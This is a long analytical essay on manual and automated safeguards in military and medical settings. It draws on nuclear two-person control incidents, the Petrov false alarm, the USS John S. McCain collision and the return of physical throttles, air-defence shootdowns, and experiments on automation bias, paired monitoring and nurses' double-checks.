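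The crew that fetched the missiles from storage used an out-of-date schedule and did not look through the small window in each missile to check what was inside. The people who towed and loaded the missiles did not check either. Before take-off, the bomber's radar navigator looked at only one side of the load, the side with the dummy warheads. The aircraft stood overnight at Minot without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana the next day, and stood there for hours more before an airman noticed the nuclear warheads. By then they had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone realizing.

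Several teams handled the missiles, and any of them could have discovered the mistake. But they all believed the missiles carried dummy warheads, and each assumed an earlier team had checked. Because the teams shared the same error, adding people provided almost no extra protection.

Two-person control applies to nuclear weapons, but once the missiles had left storage, everyone handling them thought they were harmless, so nobody followed the rules that might have exposed the mistake. The danger was that nobody would have known to guard the missiles against theft or warn rescuers after a crash. Blair notes that the regulations of the time permitted the Air Force to move nuclear weapons by air, so the flight itself was not the violation.

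The Air Force punished dozens of people and stopped storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together. It also began putting placards on nuclear weapons in storage, according to Chatham House, a research institute in London. In 2009 it created a new command to oversee its bombers and land-based missiles. The separate storage and the placards seem the most useful changes, because they let people see which missiles are nuclear without having to remember a checklist. The current missile safety rules also require a positive way to tell nuclear warheads from training shapes.

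### Open doors and shared answers

In April and May 2013, the Air Force caught two missile crews, one at Minot and one at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, leaving the blast door of their launch centre open while one officer slept. The door protects the crew from a nearby explosion and from intruders. Officials told the Associated Press that crews had done the same many more times without being caught.

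The officers broke the rule that both must be awake whenever the door is not secured. They probably knew the rule, since crews learn it early, and they probably shared a motive for breaking it, because opening and closing the door is a nuisance. The violations did not put anyone close to launching a missile, since an intruder would still have had to pass the guards on the surface. But they showed that the second officer may help break a rule instead of enforcing it.

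The Air Force punished all four officers administratively and kept the rule. The current version requires the door's pins to be extended or its latch engaged before anyone sleeps. Punishment may have made crews more careful, but it did not reduce the tedium of the task. An alarm that sounded when the door stood open for more than a few minutes would support the manual rule with a small amount of automation.

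The third case involved cheating on a monthly proficiency test for launch officers. In January 2014, the Air Force announced that it had suspended 34 officers at Malmstrom over the cheating, which investigators had discovered during a drug inquiry. Some officers had texted others the answers, and some had known about it and kept quiet. The number under investigation later rose to more than ninety.

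Widespread cheating on the exam undermined the rule's requirement that a second person be able to recognise a wrong act. The exam is one of the Air Force's checks of that ability, and the scores no longer showed who had it. Other checks remained, including the training and evaluations that crews completed in a simulator once or twice a month, according to *Minuteman Missle*, the National Park Service's history of the missile programme.

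The officers cheated mostly to advance their careers. The pass mark was 90 percent, but they believed that anything less than a perfect score would hurt their chances of promotion. When the Air Force retested its missile crews that month, more than nine in ten passed, so most of them did know the material. The system was meant to produce perfect crews, but it had given competent ones a reason to cheat. Chatham House warns that harsh penalties for mistakes can also make people afraid to report them.

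The Air Force removed several commanders, made the monthly tests pass or fail so that a perfect score no longer counted, and put more weight on training. These changes addressed the motive, unlike the punishments after the open doors. Outsiders cannot tell how well the changes worked, because the best sign of success would be honest reports of small errors, which the Air Force does not publish.

All three cases came to light by luck or through someone outside the team: an airman at another base, a visitor to the launch centre or a drug investigator. The cases can't show how often a second person corrects a mistake, because such corrections rarely make the news.

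### One president, no second key

Two launch officers can confirm that an order is authentic, but they have no way to tell whether the president was right to give it, and nobody asks them to. They do not see the satellite data or hear the president's advisers, and the message does not include the president's reasons.

The president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anybody, even if every adviser objects, and no one else holds a veto. *The President and the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016) argues that people who look for a check on this power misunderstand the system, which exists to let the president launch rather than to prevent it. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a page on the related research site The President and the Bomb, treats defying an order as separate from having a formal right to block one.

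The United States requires two people to guard a warhead but only one, the president, to start a nuclear war. Wellerstein traces this difference to the 1940s, when the argument was about whether generals or civilians should control the bomb. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman barred further atomic attacks without his explicit permission. In 1948 the National Security Council formally left the decision to the president. The aim was to take the decision away from the military, and one elected civilian seemed enough for that. Speed became the main justification later, once the Soviet Union could attack without warning.

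Kennedy did not think the arrangement was inevitable. According to a record of a 1962 conversation that Knight-Boyle quotes, he told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the decision to be the president's, but that "history had given him this power."

For much of the Cold War, presidents shared the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons with some military commanders. From 1956, President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use them, at first only in air defence and later after a major attack if they could not reach him. In January 1961, Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless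 of which was responsible, until President Johnson had the orders changed in October 1968. The last known advance permission, for air defence, ended in 1992. Two-person control in the launch centres would not have stopped a commander who misused such a permission, because the order would have been valid.

Wellerstein accepts that some officers might refuse a mad order, as some people hope, but thinks nobody should count on it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. Wellerstein explains the discharge by arguing that the credibility of the deterrent depends on officers not asking this question.

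Submarine crews may have slightly more freedom. Lewis and Tertrais mention reports that captains should contact their superiors if a launch order arrives in peacetime and seems out of place, and at least one captain has indicated that he would insist on a justification. According to Blair, a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could have taken over a radio transmitter that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic, so the Navy changed its procedures to keep crews from immediately carrying out an unexpected order. The Air Force did not do the same for Minuteman crews, because they might lose their missiles in a surprise attack if they delayed.

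A submarine crew makes a factual judgement about whether an order makes sense given what else it knows, but does not decide whether a war is wise. The crew can make this check because the submarine is hard to find. A silo's location is fixed, so the same check there would carry a greater risk of a failure to act.

Lewis and Tertrais propose that Congress require the president, if time allows, to confer with at least the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before using nuclear weapons. None of them would have a veto, so the requirement would be weaker than a second key. It would give someone a chance to point out a factual mistake, but a president determined to launch could still ignore the advice. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard states that make such decisions collectively as less credible.

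### The Soviet alternative

In the Soviet Union, formal authority over nuclear weapons rested with a committee, the Politburo, rather than with one leader. Soviet leaders also trusted lower-level commanders less. According to Blair, they refused to give generals launch authority in advance because doing so went against a political culture of central control.

If an American strike killed the Soviet leadership, nobody might be left with the authority to retaliate. Eisenhower had solved the same problem by delegation. Soviet engineers dug deep command bunkers and built a system called Perimetr to help pass on a launch order after such a strike. Blair calls it a "dead hand" that automated retaliation. Lewis and Tertrais disagree, writing that the fully automatic Dead Hand was only a concept, and that Perimetr has to be switched on and keeps a person in the decision.

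If they are right, Perimetr was a compromise. It let the leadership automate part of the process without giving a distant general full discretion, and a few officers in a bunker would still have to act. The comparison suggests that distrust of people can lead to more automation as well as to more human checks. It also shows that countries are hard to rank by the number of people who must agree, since the Soviet Union had a committee at the top and a partly automatic system underneath.

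Russia has since moved closer to the American model, with authority concentrated in a president. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds that authority appears to rest with one leader in practically every nuclear-armed state. Even in Britain, which leans towards collective decisions, the legal power may belong to the prime minister alone. Consulting others helps in a slow crisis, but a leader with only ten minutes to decide may not do it.

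### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile. They then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket plumes.

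Petrov's job was to judge whether the warning was true, which is a different task from confirming that an order is authentic. He had no launch key and could not have started a war by himself. He doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and the ground radars showed nothing. Chatham House quotes his description of "a funny feeling in his gut".

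The computer found that the sensor signals matched its model of a launch. Petrov judged that result by considering how a sensible enemy would attack and how reliable a recently installed system was likely to be, neither of which was in the program. The case is the best argument for having a person between a warning and a decision. It is also an argument for an independent source of information, since the radars gave Petrov a way to check the satellite warning.

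The Petrov incident does not clearly support two-person control. Petrov judged the warning false on his own, and a second officer would have helped only if both had to believe a warning before reporting it as real. If either could report it alone, a nervous colleague might have done so despite Petrov's doubts.

One success is also very weak evidence of how often people succeed. If officers in Petrov's position made the right call only half the time, the outcome that occurred would still have had an even chance. Petrov later said that he had been far from certain. He also thought his civilian education mattered, because his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey. Chatham House warns more generally that people who handle nuclear weapons tend to come from similar backgrounds, and that strict obedience to procedure can discourage the kind of judgement Petrov used.

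The case is famous because the warning was false. If the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have led to a failure to act, and a real first salvo could be small. To estimate how well people judge such warnings, we would need to know how often they reject false ones, how often they believe them, and how they would respond to a real attack. There are some examples of people rejecting false warnings, few public examples of people believing them and, fortunately, none of people responding to a real attack.

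### Which hazards the rule reduces

Two-person control was designed for one hazard and has side effects on the others:

| Hazard | Effect of two-person control |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | Reduces it when one person acts alone; much less against collusion or coercion |
| False warning | Almost no effect in a launch centre, where the crew sees only the order |
| Wrong information | Helps if the two people have different sources; Minot shows what happens when they share a false belief |
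| Intrusion | Makes tampering by hand harder; does not expose a false order with valid codes |
| Equipment failure | May catch a mistake in maintenance; does not prevent wear |
| Delay | Adds little when several crews vote; at least 30 minutes when only one does |

There is no public record of an unauthorised nuclear launch in any country, but this is weak evidence of how much the two-person rule contributes to preventing one. Minuteman missiles have been on alert for about 64 years. Even if unauthorised launches happened on average once every 21 years, the chance of seeing none in 64 years would be about one in twenty. The record makes a high rate unlikely, but it is consistent with an annual risk of either one in a hundred or one in a million.

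It is even harder to credit any one safeguard with preventing unauthorised launches, because the same forces also screened their people, guarded their bases and, at various times, used coded locks (PALs). American submarines went for decades without PALs and had no unauthorised launch, but this does not show that the locks are useless, because few officers may ever have wanted to launch. Nobody has run a nuclear force without two-person control for long enough to provide a comparison, and it would be reckless to try.

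The case for the two-person rule therefore rests more on how it works and what it costs than on its record. One disturbed or careless person is a plausible danger, a competent second person can often see what the first is doing, and a few extra officers cost little compared with a missile. None of this depends on old equipment, so the Air Force could replace every computer in a launch centre and still require both keys.

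## Accidents on ships and in air defence

Nuclear forces have had too few accidents to show how well manual controls work. Warships and air-defence batteries have had more, and the US Navy brought back an older kind of control after one collision. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors, injured 48 and caused more than $100 million in damage to the destroyer.

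The McCain's crew set engine power on touch screens, part of an Integrated Bridge and Navigation System that the Navy had installed a year earlier. The system let them assign control of the throttles and the steering to different stations on the bridge. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* points out that they could also do this by accident.

### How the McCain turned

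The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found no fault in the ship's steering gear or engines. Its 27 findings, which PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision* reproduces, and its own summary, NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), give this sequence:

1. The ship was steering in "backup manual" mode, in which one station could take over the steering without the agreement of the station that had it.
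2. One sailor, the helmsman, was controlling both the steering and the engines. As the ship entered the strait, the captain ordered a second sailor to take the engines at a neighbouring station, the lee helm.
3. While transferring the engines, someone also transferred the steering by mistake, probably from the lee helm. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, but it was working the whole time.
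4. The ship had needed some rudder to starboard (right) to hold its course. Nobody was applying it now, so the ship began turning to port (left), towards the tanker.
5. The lee helmsman received an order to slow down. The throttles for the two propellers were not "ganged", or linked so that they moved together, and the sailor slowed only the port one. The faster starboard propeller tightened the turn.
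6. The crew tried to regain control from a station at the stern, where someone briefly put the rudder to port. The ships collided at 5:24 in the morning.

The main console had an emergency button that would have returned steering to the bridge crew. The NTSB thinks pressing it would probably have prevented the collision.

Backup manual mode, the less automated way to steer, made the accidental transfer possible because it removed a safeguard. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes in *Machine Failing* (2024) that the captain had switched to this mode about an hour before the collision. He had got used to it partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions during sea trials. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency, which is close to the opposite of de-automation.

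### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB mainly criticised the Navy's management, giving the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight that had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and the training did not ensure that sailors could do it. The bridge crew had averaged less than five hours' rest in the previous 24, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy to trade new technology for old to help avoid ship collisions*. The captain had also chosen to rearrange the controls when other ships were close.

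The board also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, which draws on a replica that journalists built of the two stations, questions whether any amount of training could have been adequate. The Navy's manual did not fully describe how to split steering and engine control in backup mode, and it did not mention the button for ganging the throttles. Ding reports that sailors regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident.

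These explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Better training would have helped at nearly every step. Physical throttles would have helped mainly at the fifth step, because anyone nearby can see from two levers in different positions that the engines are mismatched. The NTSB found that nobody on the bridge was checking how the lee helmsman carried out orders. Physical throttles alone would not have prevented the accidental transfer of steering that began the sequence.

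### Levers beside the screens

After the collision, Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs and buys the Navy's ships, surveyed crews about their controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding programmes, said the most common request was for throttles that sailors could use. He admitted that the Navy had made the destroyers' controls "just overly complex", according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, though Galinis gave no figures. This preference does not show that sailors performed better with mechanical controls, since people often like what they already know, but the NTSB had separately found that the screens deprived the lee helmsman of feedback by touch.

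In August 2019 the Navy said it would put physical throttles on every Arleigh Burke-class destroyer that had the touch-screen system. Before the 2017 collisions it had been planning to phase out such controls. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*, the levers supplement the screens and can be mechanically locked together.

It is unclear how many ships have been changed. The first installation, on USS Ramage, was due in the summer of 2020. Army Recognition's *Northrop Grumman to procure integrated bridge and navigation systems* (2020) reports that in May of that year the Navy added $27.4 million to a contract with the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, for bridge systems, throttle kits and engineering work. Sullivan's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (2023) reports that crews from two more destroyers,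 USS Mitscher and USS Mahan, trained on the throttles in November 2022. A second article by Sullivan (2023), with almost the same title, reported that USS Fitzgerald, which had been in another fatal collision in 2017, would not get its new bridge system until the following year. These announcements name individual ships but give no total for the fleet.

Defense Daily's *U.S. Navy Looks to Neck Down 18 Configurations of Ship Control Systems* reports that the Navy had 18 versions of ship controls, nine of them on this class of destroyer alone. A sailor who transferred between destroyers might have to look for the ship's heading in a different place on the screen. Adding levers does not make the screen layouts consistent, and a gradual conversion may temporarily increase the number of variations.

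Meanwhile the software has kept changing. In 2025 the crew of USS Delbert D. Black became the first destroyer crew to train on a new government-written steering and propulsion program, originally developed for aircraft carriers (Ell, 2025, *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*). They practised in a replica destroyer bridge in Philadelphia, where instructors can simulate faults.

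### Whether accidents became rarer

The Navy's published accident figures cannot show whether the throttles worked. They cover "Class A" mishaps, which are accidents that cause a death, a permanent disability or more than $2.5 million of damage (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Navy's Afloat Accident Rate Hits Decade High, Led by MSC*, 2024). The Navy had 23 of them afloat in fiscal years 2016 to 2020, and 35 in the five years after the first throttles were due (Naval Safety Command, 2025). *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps* (Ceder, 2026) reports a ten-year high in the latest figures.

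This rise should not be blamed on the levers, because the totals include fires, broken equipment and accidents on submarines and supply ships. Naval Safety Command's *Mishap Stats FY25* (2025) lists seven serious accidents afloat in that year, only one of them a collision. Its date matches that of the collision between the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and a merchant ship near the Suez Canal. The Washington Times (2025) reports that investigators attributed the collision to poor seamanship and lack of training, and that the carrier was doing 19 knots where the canal authority recommends about 7 or 8. The carrier is not a destroyer, so its collision has no bearing on the levers.

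A useful study would compare collisions and groundings per hour at sea for destroyers with and without throttle levers. The Navy probably has much of the data, but the published statistics do not divide accidents by type of throttle. The Naval Safety Center's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) gives a target of fewer than five collisions, groundings and impacts with fixed objects a year, including minor ones.

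Even that comparison might take a long time to settle the question, because serious collisions are rare. Suppose the fleet would average one fatal collision every ten years with the screens alone, and the levers would halve that rate. The chance of no fatal collisions in six years would be 55 percent with the screens alone and 74 percent with the levers, so six years without one would be only weak evidence that the levers had helped.

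The Navy made many other changes at the same time. Two reviews after the 2017 collisions produced 117 recommendations, on subjects from crew size to sleep. Crews completed 19 percent of planned routine pierside maintenance in 2017 and nearly 90 percent in 2022, according to Navy Times' *Five years later, inside the Navy's data-driven quest* (2022). The admiral reviewing the reforms said their impact had been difficult to measure. GAO's *Navy Readiness* describes a threefold increase in ship-driving training for officers, and cites senior officials who thought it could take 16 years or more to know whether the changes had made captains better ship drivers.

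Instructors could get a faster answer from the Philadelphia simulator. They could have tired crews transfer control in heavy traffic, some with levers and some without, and time how long each crew took to notice mismatched throttles. This would test for the error that the levers should prevent, though it would not reproduce every pressure of a real voyage.

### Two air-defence failures

Air-defence crews have much less time to act than a ship's bridge crew, and their mistakes can kill people who were never a threat. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Another Patriot's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, but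 nobody died.

Ding's reconstructions show that things went wrong at different stages:

| Stage | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine output | Correct height data: the aircraft was climbing | Friendly aircraft identified as threats |
| Interface | No indication of whether height was rising or falling | Little information with which to challenge an identification |
| Training | Limited experience of the system under stress | Inexperienced crews; at least one known fault missing from their training |
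| Human decision | Captain fired about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar | Tornado battery had about one minute and fired |

The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that automated much of the tracking and classifying of aircraft. Its operators mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, they had to compare its altitudes at different times, in their heads or on paper. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for displaying the rate of change in altitude.

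One account of the error puts more of the blame on the computer. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway found evidence that Aegis had automatically replaced the airliner's track number with the one another American ship was using for it. The old number was then reassigned to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would have received data on an aircraft that really was descending. If this is right, the data were accurate but belonged to the wrong aircraft. Another explanation is that someone mistook the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude.

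In a more manual system, sailors plotting the aircraft by hand would have written down successive heights, which might have made the climb obvious, and no computer would have reassigned the aircraft's track number. But hand plotting is slow and prone to error, and the captain had only minutes to decide what to do about what he thought was an attacking fighter. A simpler remedy was to automate one more calculation, as Jaffe had wanted, and to have the computer announce any change of track number. Requiring human approval would have changed nothing, because the captain already had the final decision.

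The Patriot cases are a stronger argument for manual control, because the system misidentified aircraft. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots, whose radars often locked on to them. Testers had found that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. In the F/A-18 case, several Patriot radars close together had tracked the same aircraft, and their pulses produced a false ballistic missile track. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, recommended more operator involvement and control.

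If the extra involvement had meant only confirming what the screen displayed, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) could have led to the same result. Asking air controllers by radio whether they had a friendly aircraft in the area would have provided separate information, but it might have taken longer than the minute available. The most useful manual rule would probably have been to hold fire on doubtful tracks unless a second source confirmed them. That would have protected the three airmen but let some real missiles through.

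In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had been running so long that a timing error had spoiled its tracking. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. Crews could have avoided the fault by manually restarting the computer at regular intervals, if someone had told them how often to do it. But a human check on the decision to fire would not have helped, because the battery's radar was searching for the missile in the wrong place.

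### The Gettysburg

In December 2024 an American crew made a similar mistake when its automatic aids were unreliable. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was escorting the carrier Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times since October 2023. Just before midnight GMT on 21 December, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first jet's crew ejected moments before the missile reached the jet. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

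Two systems normally help a ship's crew recognise friendly aircraft. Link 16 is a data network through which ships and aircraft share what they detect, and Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) automatically marks friendly aircraft. Air Force Times, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that both had been failing for weeks. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the shots. According to The Washington Times, a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and did not know that the IFF was faulty. The jets appeared as unknown contacts, and observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

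The investigators blamed the people too. They found that several pieces of information should have identified the jets as friendly, and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The crew had expected Link 16 and the IFF to be working. The carrier group had held joint exercises for only two days, according to one of its officials, and the two ships had then spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart. The group's lawyer was the first on its command staff to notice a problem, seeing friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to give an order to hold fire.

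Working automation would quite possibly have prevented this shootdown. In the break-even condition, removing IFF would raise h, the chance of a false action through human error, because people would have to recognise every returning aircraft themselves. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that people naturally take over well when machines fail.

The Gettysburg case is weaker evidence about a ship whose crew had chosen manual methods and practised them. Such a crew might keep a written tally of which aircraft had taken off and landed, pass on a list of broken equipment at each change of shift, and call by radio before firing at anything on a route back to the carrier. The Gettysburg's crew had an automated system with unreliable parts, and the people on watch did not know which parts to distrust. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way applies here.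 A warning on every screen that the IFF was down would have reached the new shift even if the previous one had forgotten to mention it.

These precautions also take time, and a ship under missile attack might not have the seconds needed for a radio call. The best rule for the Gettysburg may have been a narrow one that slowed the decision to fire only when identification was unreliable and its own aircraft were due back. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted that he had not properly assessed the combined risk from the group's equipment and limited proficiency. He could also have reduced that risk by repairing the IFF or giving the ships more time to train together.

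### Ding's alternative

Ding thinks the decisive mistakes in such accidents often come years earlier, when the military and its contractors design the software. American military software has typically gone through a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements, the contractor designs and builds the program, and sailors or soldiers try it near the end, when large changes are expensive. Jaffe recalled that when RCA sent the Navy a specification for Aegis, the Navy responded with one meeting of a few hours.

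According to Ding, involving operators late in development causes accidents in three ways. Developers produce confusing displays because they do not know how operators work. They miss hazards that operators could have pointed out, such as how long a Patriot crew would leave its computer running. And when testing reveals a problem, it may be too late or too expensive to redesign the system. Ding contrasts this account with normal accident theory, which attributes accidents to complexity and tight coupling, and with high-reliability theory, which focuses on the organisation that operates the equipment. He thinks both theories begin their explanations too late, though he accepts that each explains part of what happened.

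The McCain collision fits this argument well. The Navy did not consult its own human-factors specialists when it modernised the controls, and it surveyed crews only after ten people had died. If it had asked crews ten years earlier, it might have kept the levers. Early user involvement and de-automation would then have led to the same design for different reasons. Ding's theory would support levers because crews found them better for steering, and would support more automation if crews wanted that instead, as Jaffe did for the height display.

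Ding doubted that the Navy had learned this lesson, and wrote that there was no evidence that sailors would help redesign the McCain's system. The Navy's own news stories suggest that it did listen to its users. Sullivan describes daily feedback sessions for the crews who trained on the throttles, and quotes a Fitzgerald officer who was delighted to see the crew's requests in the new software. But these are official accounts, and the feedback they describe came at the training stage, which is still rather late by Ding's standard.

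### The Kabul airlift

Ding gives the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 as an example of a better process. The US Air Force flew more than 120,000 people out in 17 days, using software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, to schedule arrivals and departures. Kessel Run developed its programs by repeatedly testing them with users. The project it replaced, which Lockheed Martin had won in 2006, still had little user involvement ten years after the Air Force set the requirements.

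The evacuation needed far more flights than the software could comfortably handle, and at times the program would not load. Within 12 hours the developers made several corrections, trying each one on a separate copy first, while liaison officers told them what the planners needed. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, thought this would have been impossible with software that users saw only when it was finished.

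The Air Force directed 2,627 flights in the operation, about 155 a day. Planning that many by hand would have been slow and would probably have caused errors too, so the case is a reasonable argument against de-automation for large, fast-changing scheduling problems. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because the software did fail and nobody knows how many mishaps a different program would have caused. Ding notes that the likely harm was also different, since an aircraft might have taken off without a tanker to refuel it and had to land in a country that would not accept its passengers.

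Ding's advice to consult users early carries little risk in nuclear command, where it would mean asking warning officers what they need from a display. His advice to revise software frequently carries more risk. In 1979, for example, simulated attack data from a software test reached NORAD's live displays. NORAD afterwards adopted the same kind of precaution as Kessel Run's separate copy. Ding says that continuous revision without fixed requirements may not suit nuclear command. Users there also have less to offer, because none of them has ever handled a real nuclear attack.

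The choice of cases limits how much they can support the theory. Ding chose three accidents that other writers had used to support the two older theories, so they are fair cases for challenging those theories. But all three were failures from the United States, and the only success was a single operation. If nine in ten military programs had used a waterfall process, there would be a 73 percent chance that three programs picked at random had all used it, even if the process had no effect on safety.

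Ding's evidence from inside each case is stronger than this count. Jaffe objected to the Aegis display long before the shootdown. GAO's auditors finished their interviews about Aegis in March 1988, four months before the shootdown, and criticised tests in which crews could guess where and when the next threat would appear. Such warnings cannot be products of hindsight. They show that late involvement left hazards in place, but they do not show how often other systems built the same way avoided accidents.

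The Gettysburg case is harder to fit to Ding's argument. The published findings concern failing equipment, a poor handover, little joint training and a bad decision, and do not link the IFF fault to how the software was developed. Early advice from sailors might have led to a clearer fault warning, but it would not have repaired the equipment. Ding expects better evidence as the Navy moves Aegis to continuous development, because researchers could then study the same combat system for years under both the old approach and the new one.

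## Experiments on human checking and manual skill

Experimenters can run the same task with and without a second checker, or with and without the machine, and count the errors. Accident investigators can't make that comparison because they can find out only what a crew did, not what it would have done under a different arrangement. But experimenters usually rely on students, simulators and harmless mistakes, so their results are better evidence of which arrangements are weak than of how often a missile crew would fail.

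### Working with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simplified version of a pilot's job on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

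The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. People who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while people without an aid missed 0.18. Psychologists call these misses omission errors. On another six events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and people followed it 3.92 times on average. These mistakes are called commission errors. Both are forms of automation bias, and in a warning centre they correspond roughly to missing a real attack and reporting a false one.

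People with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for people without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would no longer improve the total once it was wrong about one time in five. But this calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If following one false recommendation could start a war, even an aid that was wrong far less often might do more harm than good.

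### Two people watching one machine

In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether adding a second person would reduce these errors. They used 144 other students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" worked the controls, while the "co-pilot" helped to monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems in between. Pairs and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong recommendations.

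If the members of a pair had missed events independently, both would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events on average. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected such a large improvement, though it could have missed a small one. The multiplication problems may have distracted the co-pilots, but real co-pilots also have other work to do.

The researchers also tried three kinds of training. Telling people that they must verify every recommendation made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. But people who were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions. This training did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. This makes sense, because people have nothing specific to check when the aid gives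 no recommendation.

A second person adds so little partly because of social loafing, the psychologists' term for the shirking that Sagan feared among guards. One careful person is often enough to check a machine, so a partner's effort may seem unnecessary.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this effort directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. In one of their tasks, they could click on raw data to check whether an automatic controller had diagnosed the plant correctly. Some worked alone, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's score counted.

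People working alone fully checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner about 85. The partnered group also checked less as time went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. At least one partner checked 125 diagnoses. If both partners had been as diligent as the people working alone, and had skipped diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 137 between them. Loafing eliminated roughly half of the potential gain. Cymek and colleagues concluded that it had cancelled the gain completely, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. But with only 36 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

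Cymek's later experiments, in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, are stronger evidence because the automation sometimes failed. Pairs did no better than individuals, even when the researchers combined both partners' results. To see how this can happen, suppose, using invented numbers, that someone working alone catches 80 percent of failures and that loafing reduces this by a quarter, to 60 percent. If their lapses were independent, two such people would together catch 84 percent, only four percentage points more than one person working alone. They would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same failures.

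Expecting feedback on their own performance largely stopped people from loafing, and pairs then did better than individuals. A vague sense of responsibility may not be enough to improve performance. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how well they flew. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people.

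### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying it contains five milligrams. The second nurse may then confirm that the syringe contains five milligrams without checking whether that is the right dose for the patient.

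*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) examined this practice on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked compared the doses with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Of these checks, 92.5 percent were primed, only one percent (36 checks) were independent, and the other 6.5 percent were incomplete or missing.

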